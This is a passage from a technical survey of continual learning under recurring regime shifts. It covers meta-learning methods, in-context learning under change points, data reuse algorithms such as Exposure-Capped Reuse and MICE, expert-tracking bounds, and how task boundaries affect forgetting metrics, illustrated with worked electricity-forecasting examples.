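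MOCA did no better than fixed windows on a decision problem with frequent switches, where only a few situations revealed that the rewards had changed. MOCA also assumes that each new task is a fresh draw from a general population of tasks, which is a more important limitation when regimes recur. When the factory reopens, MOCA starts from how factories generally affect demand, not from what it learned about this one, so it must relearn this factory's effect, though it does so quickly. Harrison and colleagues leave the reuse of returning tasks to future work.

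### Scoring every prediction

*Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (Caccia, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2020) introduces OSAKA, a test setting for learners that have to adapt and remember at the same time. The learner first trains on one family of tasks, then faces a stream where old tasks return, unfamiliar ones appear, and the same input can require different answers. At each step the current task continues with a fixed probability, and nobody tells the learner when it ends. The score is the average accuracy over the whole stream, including the predictions just after each switch, so a learner may forget a rare task without much penalty if that improves its accuracy on common ones.

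Their own method, Continual-MAML, keeps adapting its current weights until a jump in the loss suggests a new task. It then restarts from the shared weights, which it also updates, mainly on unfamiliar data. The table gives average accuracy in percent on tasks that require telling four symbols or fonts apart, where guessing scores 25%.

| Method | Tasks last 50 steps on average | Tasks last 10 steps |
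|---|---|---|
| Adam | 59.6 | 27.5 |
| MetaCoG | 68.3 | 34.6 |
| MetaBGD | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Continual-MAML, basic version | 74.4 | 61.2 |
| MAML, pretrained, shared weights fixed | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| Continual-MAML, pretrained, all features | 86.3 | 76.3 |

MetaCoG did little better than guessing when tasks lasted ten steps, so its success in He and colleagues' experiments depended partly on long tasks. Protecting the shared weights with Bayesian gradient descent did not help here either. The basic Continual-MAML, which is much like MetaBGD without that protection, scored higher than MetaBGD in five of six comparisons and used 80% less computation. Protection may not have helped because old tasks kept returning, which refreshed the weights, and because the scoring allows some forgetting.

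*Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method, LEEDS, which flags a task switch whenever the loss on new data exceeds a threshold. On two of the OSAKA benchmarks, it detected over 99% of switches, and 92% to 97% of its alarms were correct. Cutting the average task from ten steps to four lowered its accuracy by less than three percentage points. But Sow and colleagues split the data at each step in two and let the learner adapt to one labelled half before they scored it on the other. It therefore never had to predict in a new regime before seeing labels from it, which the electricity forecaster must do after every shift.

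### Recurrent memory in reinforcement learning

A recurrent network can infer the task without any inner gradient steps. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called 3RL, in which the network compresses an agent's recent states, actions and rewards into a vector. The agent uses this vector as an extra input when it chooses an action. Replaying old episodes prevents forgetting in the shared weights.

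On a sequence of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, 3RL outperformed all the other continual learners, including those given the task's identity. It matched a version of itself trained on all 20 tasks at once. Gradients from different tasks conflicted less in 3RL, which may explain part of its success. But the tasks never returned during training, and the replay rule used task boundaries to separate old data from new. Caccia and colleagues suggest that favouring recently collected data would have the same effect without boundaries.

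### Adapting without changing the weights

Transformers can even adapt with all their weights frozen, by reading recent examples as part of their input. This is called in-context learning. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that examples in the context can become misleading after a shift and useful again when an old regime returns, so the model has to determine which ones still apply.

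One simple solution is to give older examples less weight. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analyse gated linear attention, a transformer component that multiplies its running summary of the past by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. They prove that when the target drifts gradually, this gives lower error than weighting all examples equally. But it works poorly when an earlier task returns abruptly. With $\lambda = 0.99$, an example loses half its weight every 69 steps, so readings from A would have less than a ten-thousandth of their original weight after 1,000 hours of B.

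Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, study abrupt shifts. In their model, one linear rule generates the data up to an unknown change point and another generates the rest. The best prediction averages over every candidate change point $k$:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_k p_k(t)\, m_k(t), \qquad m_k(t) = x_t^\top \big(\lambda I + \sigma^{-2} A_k\big)^{-1} \sigma^{-2}\, b_k$$

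Here $A_k$ is the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $b_k$ is the sum of $x_i y_i$, both over the examples after $k$. $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero. So $m_k$ is the ridge regression estimate from the data since the candidate change. The probability that the change happened at $k$ is $p_k$.

Suppose a series reads 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The prior for each regime's mean is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3. Three candidates are equally likely at first:

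| Change comes after | New regime's readings | Probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 2 | 0, 3, 3 | 0.06 | 1.93 |
| Reading 3 | 3, 3 | 0.90 | 2.84 |
| Reading 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 2.70 |

The weighted prediction is 2.78.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a four-layer transformer can compute this average as closely as desired:

1. The first layer computes running totals of $x_i x_i^\top$, $x_i y_i$ and $y_i^2$ at every position.
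2. In the second layer, one attention head per candidate looks up the totals at that candidate's position. Subtracting them from the latest totals leaves the sums for the new regime alone.
3. The last two layers turn these sums into predictions and probabilities, and add up the result.

The proof gets the probabilities wrong because it cancels the terms for how well each candidate explains the data before the change. These terms differ between candidates, since each assigns different readings to the old regime. In the example above, the formula as written would wrongly give 78% of the weight to a change after reading 4. The mistake looks easy to fix, because the second layer already retrieves the totals needed for the missing terms. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to test whether training finds them.

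### What timing information adds

The number of attention heads in this construction grows with the number of candidates. If the model is given an interval containing the change, it needs only one head for each position in that interval, and if it is given the exact time, it needs only one head in total. Dudley and colleagues supply this information through the positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each example's position in the sequence.

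They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples with a change between steps 10 and 20, and tested them with the change at step 12. A model given the time of the change in advance had the lowest error before it, because it did not have to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed. At the change, its error rose to about the level of a model with no data. The errors of the other models rose almost ten times higher, because they were still applying the old rule. A model told of the change just after it happened caught up in one step, while those not given the exact time needed several more examples.

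The trained models closely matched the best possible predictor for the information they had. When the new rule was roughly the negative of the old one, the informed model learned to use the old data instead of discarding it. Results were similar for sequences in which each state depends on the previous one. But every sequence contained only one change, so these experiments do not test whether a transformer can recall A after an interval of B.

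Two tests on real data used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, without retraining it. In the first, the model forecast infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy between 1980 and 2021. Giving it the time until or since the policy change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, which had to predict past it. The advantage faded afterward, as the new data reflected the change. All versions also received the expected direction of the policy's effect.

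The second test concerned announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The model predicted the next day's value of the federal funds rate and of the S&P 500 share index, although the paper's abstract calls this volatility forecasting. For both series, error was lowest when the model was given the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement, and highest when it was given no timing information. The dates came from the Federal Reserve's historical records, which include emergency meetings. If the researchers kept those in, the model would have had advance notice of some meetings that no forecaster could have known were coming.

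Dudley and colleagues report this error only as an average over all days, so it is unclear how much of the gain came around announcements. Errors around a change can be much larger than the average. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites a study of traffic speeds in which the average error was 3 mph but errors during transitions were near 11 mph.

Both real tests show the value of knowing the date of a shift, which a learner facing unannounced shifts does not know. Even when the date is known, a pretrained model may use it poorly. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, three forecasting models that accept extra inputs, consistently underused inputs that signalled what was coming. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved its performance on some patterns and worsened it on others.

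### When recent data do not reveal the task

Every method here depends on recent examples that differ between regimes. Suppose the factory runs only during the day and closes for good one evening. That night's demand is the same as before, so no learner can infer the closure from it, and the first morning forecasts will be wrong. Every morning, a context of six readings would also have lost the evidence from the previous day, because it would contain only night-time readings. The context therefore has to cover the hours when the regimes differ.

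Sow and colleagues prove a bound on regret with a related trade-off. As tasks become more alike, one term shrinks because a shared starting point suits all of them, but the other term, for detection errors, can grow because similar tasks are harder to tell apart.

Late labels also delay recognition. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, trained a classifier on CLOC, a stream of photographs labelled by where they were taken. Accuracy fell from 20.2% with immediate labels to 11.7% when labels arrived 100 steps late, and about half of the loss came from the first ten steps of delay. More computation recovered only part of the loss. None of the 12 methods they tried for learning from the newest unlabelled images beat waiting for the labels.

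Replaying stored, labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones did help. This works if images from different regimes look different, but not if the regimes differ only in their targets.

Inference is worthwhile only if regimes last long enough. When two regimes alternate, as in the one-weight example, a learner that commits to one regime beats a fixed compromise only if it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If labels arrive $d$ steps late, it makes at least $d + 1$ wrong predictions after each unannounced shift, even if a single label is enough to identify the regime. The regimes must therefore last more than $4(d+1)$ steps.

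For hourly data, the minimum is just over four hours when labels arrive immediately and just over 100 hours when they arrive a day late. Noise raises both figures because the learner then needs several labels to be sure. Averaging over possible change points, as MOCA does, limits the damage by moving predictions towards the middle when a shift seems likely.

The inference can also fail on tasks unlike any in training. Sow and colleagues pretrained several methods on handwritten characters and then mixed in digits and pictures of clothing. ANIL, which adapts only its last layer to each task, scored 96.5% on the characters, 42.1% on the digits and 40.1% on the clothing. MAML, which adapts every layer, reached 62.0% on the digits and 54.7% on the clothing. LEEDS, which also kept updating its shared weights on the new data, reached 96.4% and 82.9%. A frozen transformer cannot do this. If a new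 regime lies outside what its training prepared it for, more context may not be enough, and its weights must be updated, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

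## When recalling old knowledge beats relearning it

When the factory reopens, the electricity forecaster could ignore everything it has stored and relearn factory-open demand from new readings. Relearning needs no memory and avoids errors from bad records. Recall is better only if it reduces error enough to outweigh these advantages. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) calculate this reduction for a very simple stream in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*.

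### The value of recurrence

The stream has $T$ readings, each equal to the current regime's mean plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean shifts abruptly $S$ times but takes only $M$ different values. The learner predicts the mean before each reading, and its regret is the sum of its absolute errors. It is given $\sigma$ but not $T$, $S$, $M$, the means or the times of the shifts. The electricity stream fits this description if the readings are the errors of a fixed baseline forecast. The average error changes when the factory closes.

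An average of $n$ readings from one regime is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Over a regime of $N$ readings, the errors add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \approx 2\sigma\sqrt N$$

If the learner is told about every shift and starts again each time, its regret over about $S$ regimes of length $T/S$ is roughly $S \cdot 2\sigma\sqrt{T/S} = 2\sigma\sqrt{ST}$. If it is also told which regime has returned, it can pool all the readings from that regime. It then estimates only $M$ means, each from about $T/M$ readings, and its regret is $2\sigma\sqrt{MT}$.

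With $T$ = 160,000, $S$ = 400, $M$ = 4 and $\sigma$ = 1, the loss is 8,000 for relearning and 800 for perfect reuse, ignoring constant factors. The loss from relearning is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S/M}$, so recall becomes more valuable as the same few regimes keep returning.

Recalling old knowledge reduces error less when the old conditions return only once. If the factory reopens for 1,000 hours and the noise is normally distributed, relearning A's mean from scratch gives a total error of about 49 standard deviations. Adding the new readings to 2,000 stored ones gives about 16. The difference is 33 standard deviations, and 13 of those come from the first 100 hours.

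### How Exposure-Capped Reuse works

Perfect reuse requires information that the learner lacks. Gafni and colleagues propose an algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse (ECR), that tries to come close without it:

1. Use the odd-numbered readings to detect shifts and select stored data, and the even-numbered ones to make predictions. The noise that influenced a selection then cannot also bias the prediction.
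2. For every possible split of the readings since the last alarm, compute the standardized difference between the averages before and after it:
$$D = \frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\lvert \bar x_1 - \bar x_2\rvert$$
If the largest value exceeds a slowly rising threshold, store the current block of readings and start a new one.
3. Compute the same statistic between the current block and each stored block. A stored block is compatible if the value is small enough.
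4. Predict with the average of the current block and all compatible blocks that are still in use. Call the number of readings in this average $W$.
5. Add $1/W$ to the "exposure" of each stored block that contributed. Retire a block when its exposure reaches a budget, which is 4 in the main theorem.

Just after an alarm, the current block has so few readings that nearly every stored block passes the compatibility test. ECR therefore starts with a blend of old regimes and drops the wrong ones as more readings arrive.

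The thresholds determine how long this takes. Suppose the factory's closure shifts demand by one standard deviation, and ignore noise. With the thresholds from the proofs, ECR would take about 117 hours to detect the closure, and after the reopening it would never reject the factory-closed readings. Gafni and colleagues used much lower thresholds in their main simulations. With those, ECR would detect the closure in about 34 hours, and it would reject the factory-closed readings about 30 hours after detecting the reopening.

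### Why moderate reuse is best

Late alarms and missed short regimes both contaminate ECR's stored blocks. Missed shifts can also make later ones harder to detect, an effect that the same researchers call "endogenous confounding" in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026). For example, if the detector's reference average mixes equal numbers of readings with means of 0 and 2, a new regime with a mean of 1 matches that average. The algorithm in that paper restarts after each alarm and never reuses old data. It doesn't try to detect every shift, because very small or brief ones add little error. ECR uses this algorithm's detector, and its experiments use the full algorithm as the no-reuse baseline.

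Reexamining the data later cannot fully correct the block boundaries. If the mean jumps by half a standard deviation, even a method that knows both means and can examine the entire stream will, for some shift times, misplace the boundary by four or more readings at least 9% of the time.

The exposure cap limits the damage from the remaining contamination. For example, suppose a stored block contributes 1,000 readings, 17 of them from a regime one standard deviation away. A prediction based on this block alone has a bias of 17/1,000 = 0.017, which is smaller than the typical error from noise, about 0.025. The noise averages out as more readings from the regime arrive, but the same 17 bad readings can bias thousands of predictions. Each use adds 0.001 to the block's exposure, so the block reaches a cap of 4 after 4,000 predictions, with a total bias of 68. Newer blocks from the same regime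 then replace it.

Gafni and colleagues prove that the cap is necessary for ECR. They construct a stream on which ECR without the cap has regret of at least order $T^{5/8}$, up to a logarithmic factor, while perfect reuse would have regret of only order $\sqrt T$.

A simulation varied how much of the early stored data came from the wrong regime. With clean data, more reuse always did at least as well as less. At 30% and 40% contamination, a reuse budget of 2 worked best among those tested. Compared with unlimited reuse, a budget of 4 increased regret by 13.6 when the data were clean and reduced it by 241 at 40% contamination. A cap is therefore a sensible precaution for a learner that cannot tell how clean its records are.

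### What frequent shifts cost

However well a learner reuses data, it has to notice each shift first. As with CUSUM, the delay for a jump of size $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, and each prediction in the meantime is wrong by about $\Delta$. Each shift therefore costs about $\sigma^2/\Delta$, times a logarithm. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between any two means, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

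$$\max\left\{\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_{\min}}\, S \log\frac{T}{S},\;\; \sigma\sqrt{MT}\right\}$$

For fixed noise and gaps, ECR's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{MT} + S\sqrt M$, up to logarithmic factors. It therefore matches perfect reuse, again up to logarithmic factors, as long as $S$ grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. The lower bound shows that any other algorithm also needs this condition to match perfect reuse.

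The example above has $S = \sqrt T = 400$, which is at the limit. With a gap of one standard deviation, the detection term is about 2,400 before constants, three times the 800 for estimating the means. With 4,000 shifts, or one every 40 readings, the detection term rises to about 14,800. Frequent shifts therefore reduce the share of the total error that recall removes, but they don't favour relearning, because a learner that relearns every regime also has to detect the shifts.

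Recalling old knowledge also saves less under squared error, because the extra loss from having to estimate a mean grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings. In a simulation with 262,144 readings, ECR's percentage advantage over relearning shrank steadily as the loss moved from absolute to squared error, though some advantage remained. Gafni and colleagues have not proved a guarantee for ECR under squared error, which is used to score many forecasters.

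The main simulation used four means spaced six standard deviations apart, so the regimes were easy to tell apart. As $T$ increased from about 4,000 to a million, regret grew as $T^{0.725}$ without reuse, $T^{0.540}$ with ECR and $T^{0.490}$ with perfect reuse. The theoretical exponents are 0.75 without reuse and 0.5 with perfect reuse.

Two further tests used recorded data. With noise from a cloud server's processor load, ECR had 16.9% less regret than relearning. With readings from an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors, ECR's average error was 0.091 parts per million, compared with 0.117 for relearning and 0.112 for an exponentially weighted average. The researchers set the order and length of the regimes in both tests, so neither test measures how often useful recurrences happen naturally.

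### Measuring the gain from the relearning curve

For a simple average, error always falls as $\sigma/\sqrt n$ during relearning. Other models may need 50 examples to learn one regime and more than 1,000 to learn another. *Recall or Relearn?* gives a formula for the value of recall when the number of examples needed varies in this way. Its method, MICE (Mixture of In-Context Experts), freezes TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, and changes only the labelled rows in its context. Rows arrive in batches of 100, and their labels arrive one batch later. When a regime returns, MICE can use a stored context of up to 1,000 rows or rebuild one from new labels.

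Let $a(n)$ be the model's accuracy with $n$ rows from the regime as context. The regime lasts $J$ batches of $B$ rows, the stored context holds $n_c$ rows, and a context can hold at most $C$. The average gain in accuracy from recall is

$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\big[a(n_c) - a(\min(jB, C))\big]_+ + \zeta, \qquad \lvert\zeta\rvert \le \frac1J$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. The sum is the area between the stored context's accuracy and the relearning curve, counted only where the curve is lower. The term $\zeta$ covers the first batch, which both learners predict before they have any labels from the returning regime.

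Take a regime that lasts ten batches and a stored context that gives 90% accuracy. The relearning curve is invented.

| Batches of new labels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after relearning (%) | 50 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Advantage of recall (points) | 40 | 30 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Recall's advantages over relearning add up to 132 points, an average of 13.2 points per batch over ten batches, before counting any difference in the first batch. If the regime lasted 20 batches, the average gain would halve to 6.6 points. If relearning reached 88% after one batch and 90% after two, the average gain over ten batches would be only 0.2 points.

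The formula assumes that the stored context is pure and that the relearner empties its context exactly at the shift. It also assumes that, on every labelled batch, the better of these two options beats all other contexts by a clear margin. MICE's fast weighting then follows the better option from the second batch on, so the gain in each batch is the difference between the two options when recall is ahead and zero otherwise.

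When the experimenters supplied the true boundaries, the measured area was within 0.7 points of the prediction in all six combinations of difficulty and regime length. Without them, the formula still ranked the full method's gains over resetting fairly well (rank correlation 0.83).

### How MICE builds and weights its contexts

MICE detects shifts by tracking the error rate it gets when the latest 300 rows are the context. It compares the rate before and after each of the last few batch boundaries, and reports a shift if the rate rises by more than a margin. With 500 rows before the boundary and 100 after it, the margin is about 20 percentage points. MICE does not detect shifts that don't raise the error rate. It also closes a segment after 500 rows if it has found no shift by the time three more batches have labels. It stores only segments of at least 300 rows.

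To decide whether a closed segment belongs with a stored context, MICE uses that context to predict the segment's labels. It then compares that error with the model's error when each half of the segment serves as context for the other. If the best stored context adds no more than two percentage points of error, MICE merges the segment into it. Otherwise the segment becomes a new context. The pool holds up to 12 contexts, and MICE discards the least recently used one when it needs room.

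The fast level of weighting uses only the last labelled batch. A context with average log-loss $\ell_k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-10\ell_k}$. If two contexts have losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the better one gets 99.3% of the weight. If their losses differ by only 0.01, the split is 52.5% to 47.5%, and small random fluctuations can change which one gets more weight. On the real streams that *Recall or Relearn?* tested, the median difference in loss between the best two contexts was about 0.01.

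A slow level therefore mixes the fast level's prediction with that of a plain window of the last 1,000 rows, according to their losses over roughly the last ten batches. This guarantees that MICE's total loss, with older batches discounted, exceeds the window's by at most $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The guarantee is loose, since the loss on a batch is at most 1 and the discounted total is at most 10. The largest excess on 33 development streams was 0.15.

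### When a reset is enough

On three standard synthetic streams, the plain 1,000-row window was only 17% to 51% accurate over the first five batches after an old regime returned, compared with at least 99% for a context of correct old rows. But a learner that emptied its context at each detected shift scored 81% to 88% over the same batches. Most of the window's failure therefore came from keeping rows from the wrong regime, which a reset fixes without any memory of earlier regimes.

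The model learned regimes in streams of this type from only about 200 rows. Across 30 streams from six such generators, the formula predicted a gain of at most 0.4 points over resetting, and MICE gained 0.1 points. Resetting is therefore the right baseline for a recall method, since a method may beat a window full of outdated data only because it forgets quickly.

Memory helped more when regimes were hard to learn, provided MICE divided the stream into segments that lined up with the regimes. With aligned, fixed segments of 500 rows, MICE beat resetting by 3.09 points on eight synthetic streams. When every shift fell 200 rows into a segment, it did 3.67 points worse than resetting. Realigning the segments restored the gain to 3.01 points.

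Detecting the shifts mostly solved this problem. On 72 new synthetic streams with shifts at random positions, MICE beat resetting on 70, by 2.85 points on average. The gain was 5.17 points when regimes lasted 500 rows and 1.48 when they lasted 2,000, in line with the formula. The detector found 570 of 576 shifts within a batch or so, partly because these shifts changed many labels at once.

The evidence from real data is weaker. MICE was more accurate than the 1,000-row window on 24 of 29 real streams. It was 0.58 points more accurate on average across all the streams and never fell more than 0.23 points behind. In a version of MICE with fixed segments, removing the stored contexts lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points on these streams, compared with 5.6 on the synthetic ones. A 3,000-row window took less than half the computing time of that version and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 streams.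 MICE still had the higher average, by 0.31 points, because it was 3 to 7 points more accurate on five streams with sharp changes, one of which follows a daily cycle.

Resetting was also a poor choice on the real streams, where it did 1.8 points worse than the 1,000-row window on average and 9.6 points worse on one stream. If shifts are small or alarms are often false, emptying the context throws away useful data.

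### Switching among a small set of experts

The idea of learning each regime only once is much older than these methods. In the classic problem, a learner receives predictions from $n$ experts at every step and tries to do almost as well as the best sequence of experts with $k$ switches. The standard Fixed-Share algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that shrinks as its loss grows, then mixes in a small fraction $\alpha$ of the equal starting weights so that no expert's weight vanishes. Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012) compare this mixing to a weak restart in *Putting Bayes to sleep*.

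Freund asked whether a learner could do better if the best sequence kept returning to a pool of only $m$ experts. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, solved this problem by mixing in the weights from all earlier steps instead of equal weights. Suppose there are 20,000 experts, $\alpha = 0.01$, and one expert held nearly all the weight for half of the past. When that expert becomes the best again, Fixed-Share guarantees it a weight of only 0.0000005, while mixing in the average of past weights gives it about 0.005. With the larger weight, the expert needs little more than a third as much evidence to take over.

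Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, set out the regret bounds side by side. For log-loss they are

$$\text{Fixed-Share:}\quad (k+1)\ln n + k\ln\tfrac{T-1}{k} + k$$

$$\text{past weights:}\quad m\ln n + 2k\ln\tfrac{T-1}{k} + k\ln(m-1) + k + k\ln\ln(eT)$$

Fixed-Share pays $\ln n$ to find the right expert after every switch. With memory, the learner pays this only once for each expert in the pool, but it pays twice for the timing of each switch. With 500,000 experts, 4,000 steps and 40 switches, the formulas give these bounds:

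| Experts in the pool | Fixed-Share | Past weights | Ideal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 762 | 594 | 332 |
| 20 | 762 | 878 | 570 |

Memory improves the guarantee when the pool is small and worsens it when half the switches lead to new experts. A known algorithm achieves the ideal bound but takes exponential time. Robinson and Herbster narrow the gap to that bound with a fast algorithm that avoids being penalized twice the first time it learns each expert. Under mild conditions on $n$, its bound is better than Fixed-Share's whenever at least one switch returns to an earlier expert.

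Bousquet and Warmuth's experiments show the same trade-off. Ten good experts took turns for 200 steps each. The method with memory did slightly worse than Fixed-Share during the first cycle, when every expert was new, and clearly better when the cycle repeated.

ECR's bound has a similar structure, with one term for each distinct regime and another for each shift. But ECR has to estimate the regimes from noisy, partly contaminated readings, whereas the classic theory assumes the experts are given. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, ask whether experts that learn during the stream should each train on all the data or only on the segments where they are in use. Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm handles training on all the data, and Koolen and van Erven extend it to training on selected segments. The electricity forecaster needs to train each expert only on the segments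 where it is in use, so that B's readings don't overwrite the expert for A.

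## How forgetting is measured, and why the answer depends on where tasks are cut

Reservoir replay and Bayesian gradient descent can train without task boundaries, but the usual scores for forgetting require them. Backward transfer, for example, depends on where each task ends, which the evaluator has to decide when the data arrive as a continuous stream.

In the one-weight example, where the wrong regime's weight gives a loss of 2, measured forgetting depends heavily on where the evaluator cuts the tasks. Suppose the learner adapts to each regime almost at once, and the evaluator splits the first 3,000 hours into two tasks. If the cut is at hour 2,000, the first task contains only factory-open readings. The learner's loss on that task is 0 just after training and 2 at hour 3,000, so it seems to have forgotten everything. If the cut is at hour 2,500, the first task also contains 500 factory-closed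 readings. The learner has already switched to B when that task ends, so its loss on the task is 1.6 both then and at hour 3,000, and measured forgetting is zero even though its forecasts are the same as before.

### One stream cut three ways

In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider. They used a transformer to forecast the average connection length for 100 network addresses, ten minutes ahead. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the model and training budget fixed.

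Each cell below gives the results for 9-, 30- and 44-day tasks, in that order. Errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is the final error on a task minus the lowest earlier error on that task. Backward transfer is the fall in error after later training, so a positive value means the error fell.

| Method | Error | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 12.58 / 10.58 / 30.38 | 0.08 / 0.11 / 5.71 | 0.36 / 0.10 / −5.65 |
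| Replay | 13.04 / 10.88 / 30.88 | 0.20 / −0.01 / 2.15 | 1.67 / 0.45 / −1.95 |
| EWC | 13.43 / 10.77 / 26.95 | −0.03 / −0.01 / −0.27 | 0.60 / 0.11 / 0.75 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 / 10.52 / 27.04 | 0.07 / 0.10 / −0.54 | 0.89 / 0.21 / 0.62 |

Plain training forgets a good deal with 44-day tasks, but an evaluator using 9-day or 30-day tasks would conclude that it hardly forgets and needs no remedy. EWC has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks, though its error there is only slightly lower than that of Learning without Forgetting.

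The rankings within each cut are more trustworthy than the changes in error between cuts. Filat and colleagues divided the target by its largest training value in each task, so moving the boundaries also changed the units of the error. The cut also affected training, because the network made repeated passes over each task before moving to the next.

They also propose a way to check how sensitive a set of tasks is to its exact boundaries before training any model:

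1. Measure the distance between the data in neighbouring tasks, and between the data in tasks further apart. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values in one task would have to move, on average, to match those in the other.
2. Treat the two lists of distances as two distributions. One describes abrupt changes, and the other describes how far later data differ from much earlier data.
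3. Move every boundary at random by up to a day and recompute both distributions.
4. If the distributions have moved by $D_{\text{near}}$ and $D_{\text{far}}$, combine them as $\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\text{near}}^2 + \tfrac12 D_{\text{far}}^2}$, and average over the random moves.

Sensitivity to small moves of the task boundaries was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. Some of this trend is expected, since a day is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day one. Low sensitivity also doesn't show that a task length is a good choice. The 44-day split was the least sensitive, but its results differed most from the others.

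If the data follow a cycle, shifting the task boundaries slightly can change which tasks look like repeats of earlier ones.

### When the cut changes the learner

*Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of moving a task boundary. If the update rule ignores boundaries, as in plain online training, the loss on each example stays the same and only the forgetting score changes. If the method acts at boundaries, as EWC does when it saves its weights, moving a boundary produces a different trained model.

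In their experiments, a "student" network learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights move along a fixed path. They sampled 5, 10 or 50 points along the path as tasks and divided 10,000 training examples equally among them. After the student had trained on the whole stream, they tested it on every task.

With finer cuts, the student did worse on parts of the path that were unlike the final task and better on parts that resembled it, even when those had come much earlier. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed this pattern, and shuffling them removed any link between a task's position on the path and how well the student retained it. When the teacher's path was longer, so that its tasks had less in common, the final error rose across all the tasks.

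These results show that granularity, order and similarity affect measured forgetting, but they don't isolate the effect of the scoring. A student with five tasks trains on five fixed versions of the teacher, while one with 50 tasks trains on 50, so the training data differ as well as the scoring. A direct test would train one student once and score it with several sets of task boundaries.

Published benchmarks often don't specify how to divide the data into tasks. According to Korte and colleagues, researchers run Split CIFAR-100 with 2 to 50 classes per task and commonly group the classes at random, so two papers reporting results on it may have used different streams. Korte and colleagues also cite a study by Jhajj and Lin in which dividing a knowledge graph by relation type instead of at random increased forgetting by about 9.8 percentage points.

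### What different scores reward

Final average accuracy rewards remembering every regime, including those that never return. Predict-then-train accuracy scores each prediction before the learner trains on the answer, so it rewards fast adaptation and gives common regimes more weight. It does not need task boundaries, but evaluators sometimes add them. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes how the CLEAR image benchmark divides photographs from 2004 to 2014 into time periods and scores predictions on each period before training on it.

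Recovery time is the number of examples a learner needs after a shift to reach a target accuracy. The target should be the same for all learners, because a learner that was never very accurate has less to recover. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends measuring performance before and after the shift as well as recovery, which separates the immediate drop in performance from the adaptation that follows. Remembering an earlier regime improves accuracy when it returns, but the measured accuracy also depends on how long the evaluator keeps counting after the return.

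Two invented learners show how these scores can disagree. The stream goes through regime A, regime B and then A again, with 1,000 examples each time. The "relearner" is 50% accurate for the first 100 examples of every regime and 95% accurate after that, and it keeps nothing from earlier regimes. The "keeper" takes 300 examples to learn a new regime and then reaches only 90% accuracy, but it can recall an old regime after ten examples. Before the final test on each regime, both learners get ten labelled examples from it.

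| Score | Relearner | Keeper |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy on A and B | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Predict-then-train accuracy, whole stream | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| Recovery time after the shift to B | 100 examples | 300 examples |
| Recovery time after A returns | 100 examples | 10 examples |
| Accuracy on the first 100 examples after A returns | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 examples after A returns | 90.5% | 89.6% |

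The relearner has higher predict-then-train accuracy than the keeper because the regimes are long. If A and B alternated every 200 examples, the relearner would score 72.5%, and the keeper would score 88% once it had learned both.

In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) analyse the same tension using the average error on the next observation. They compare a learner that trains on a mixture of all tasks so far with one that resets at each switch and trains only on the current task. Old data can give the first learner a head start, but if the tasks conflict, they also bias it for as long as the task lasts. The bias outweighs the head start once the task exceeds a critical duration. For example, if old data reduce error by a total of 40 units early in a task but add 0.1 units at every step, the learner that resets has the lower total error on tasks longer than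 400 steps.

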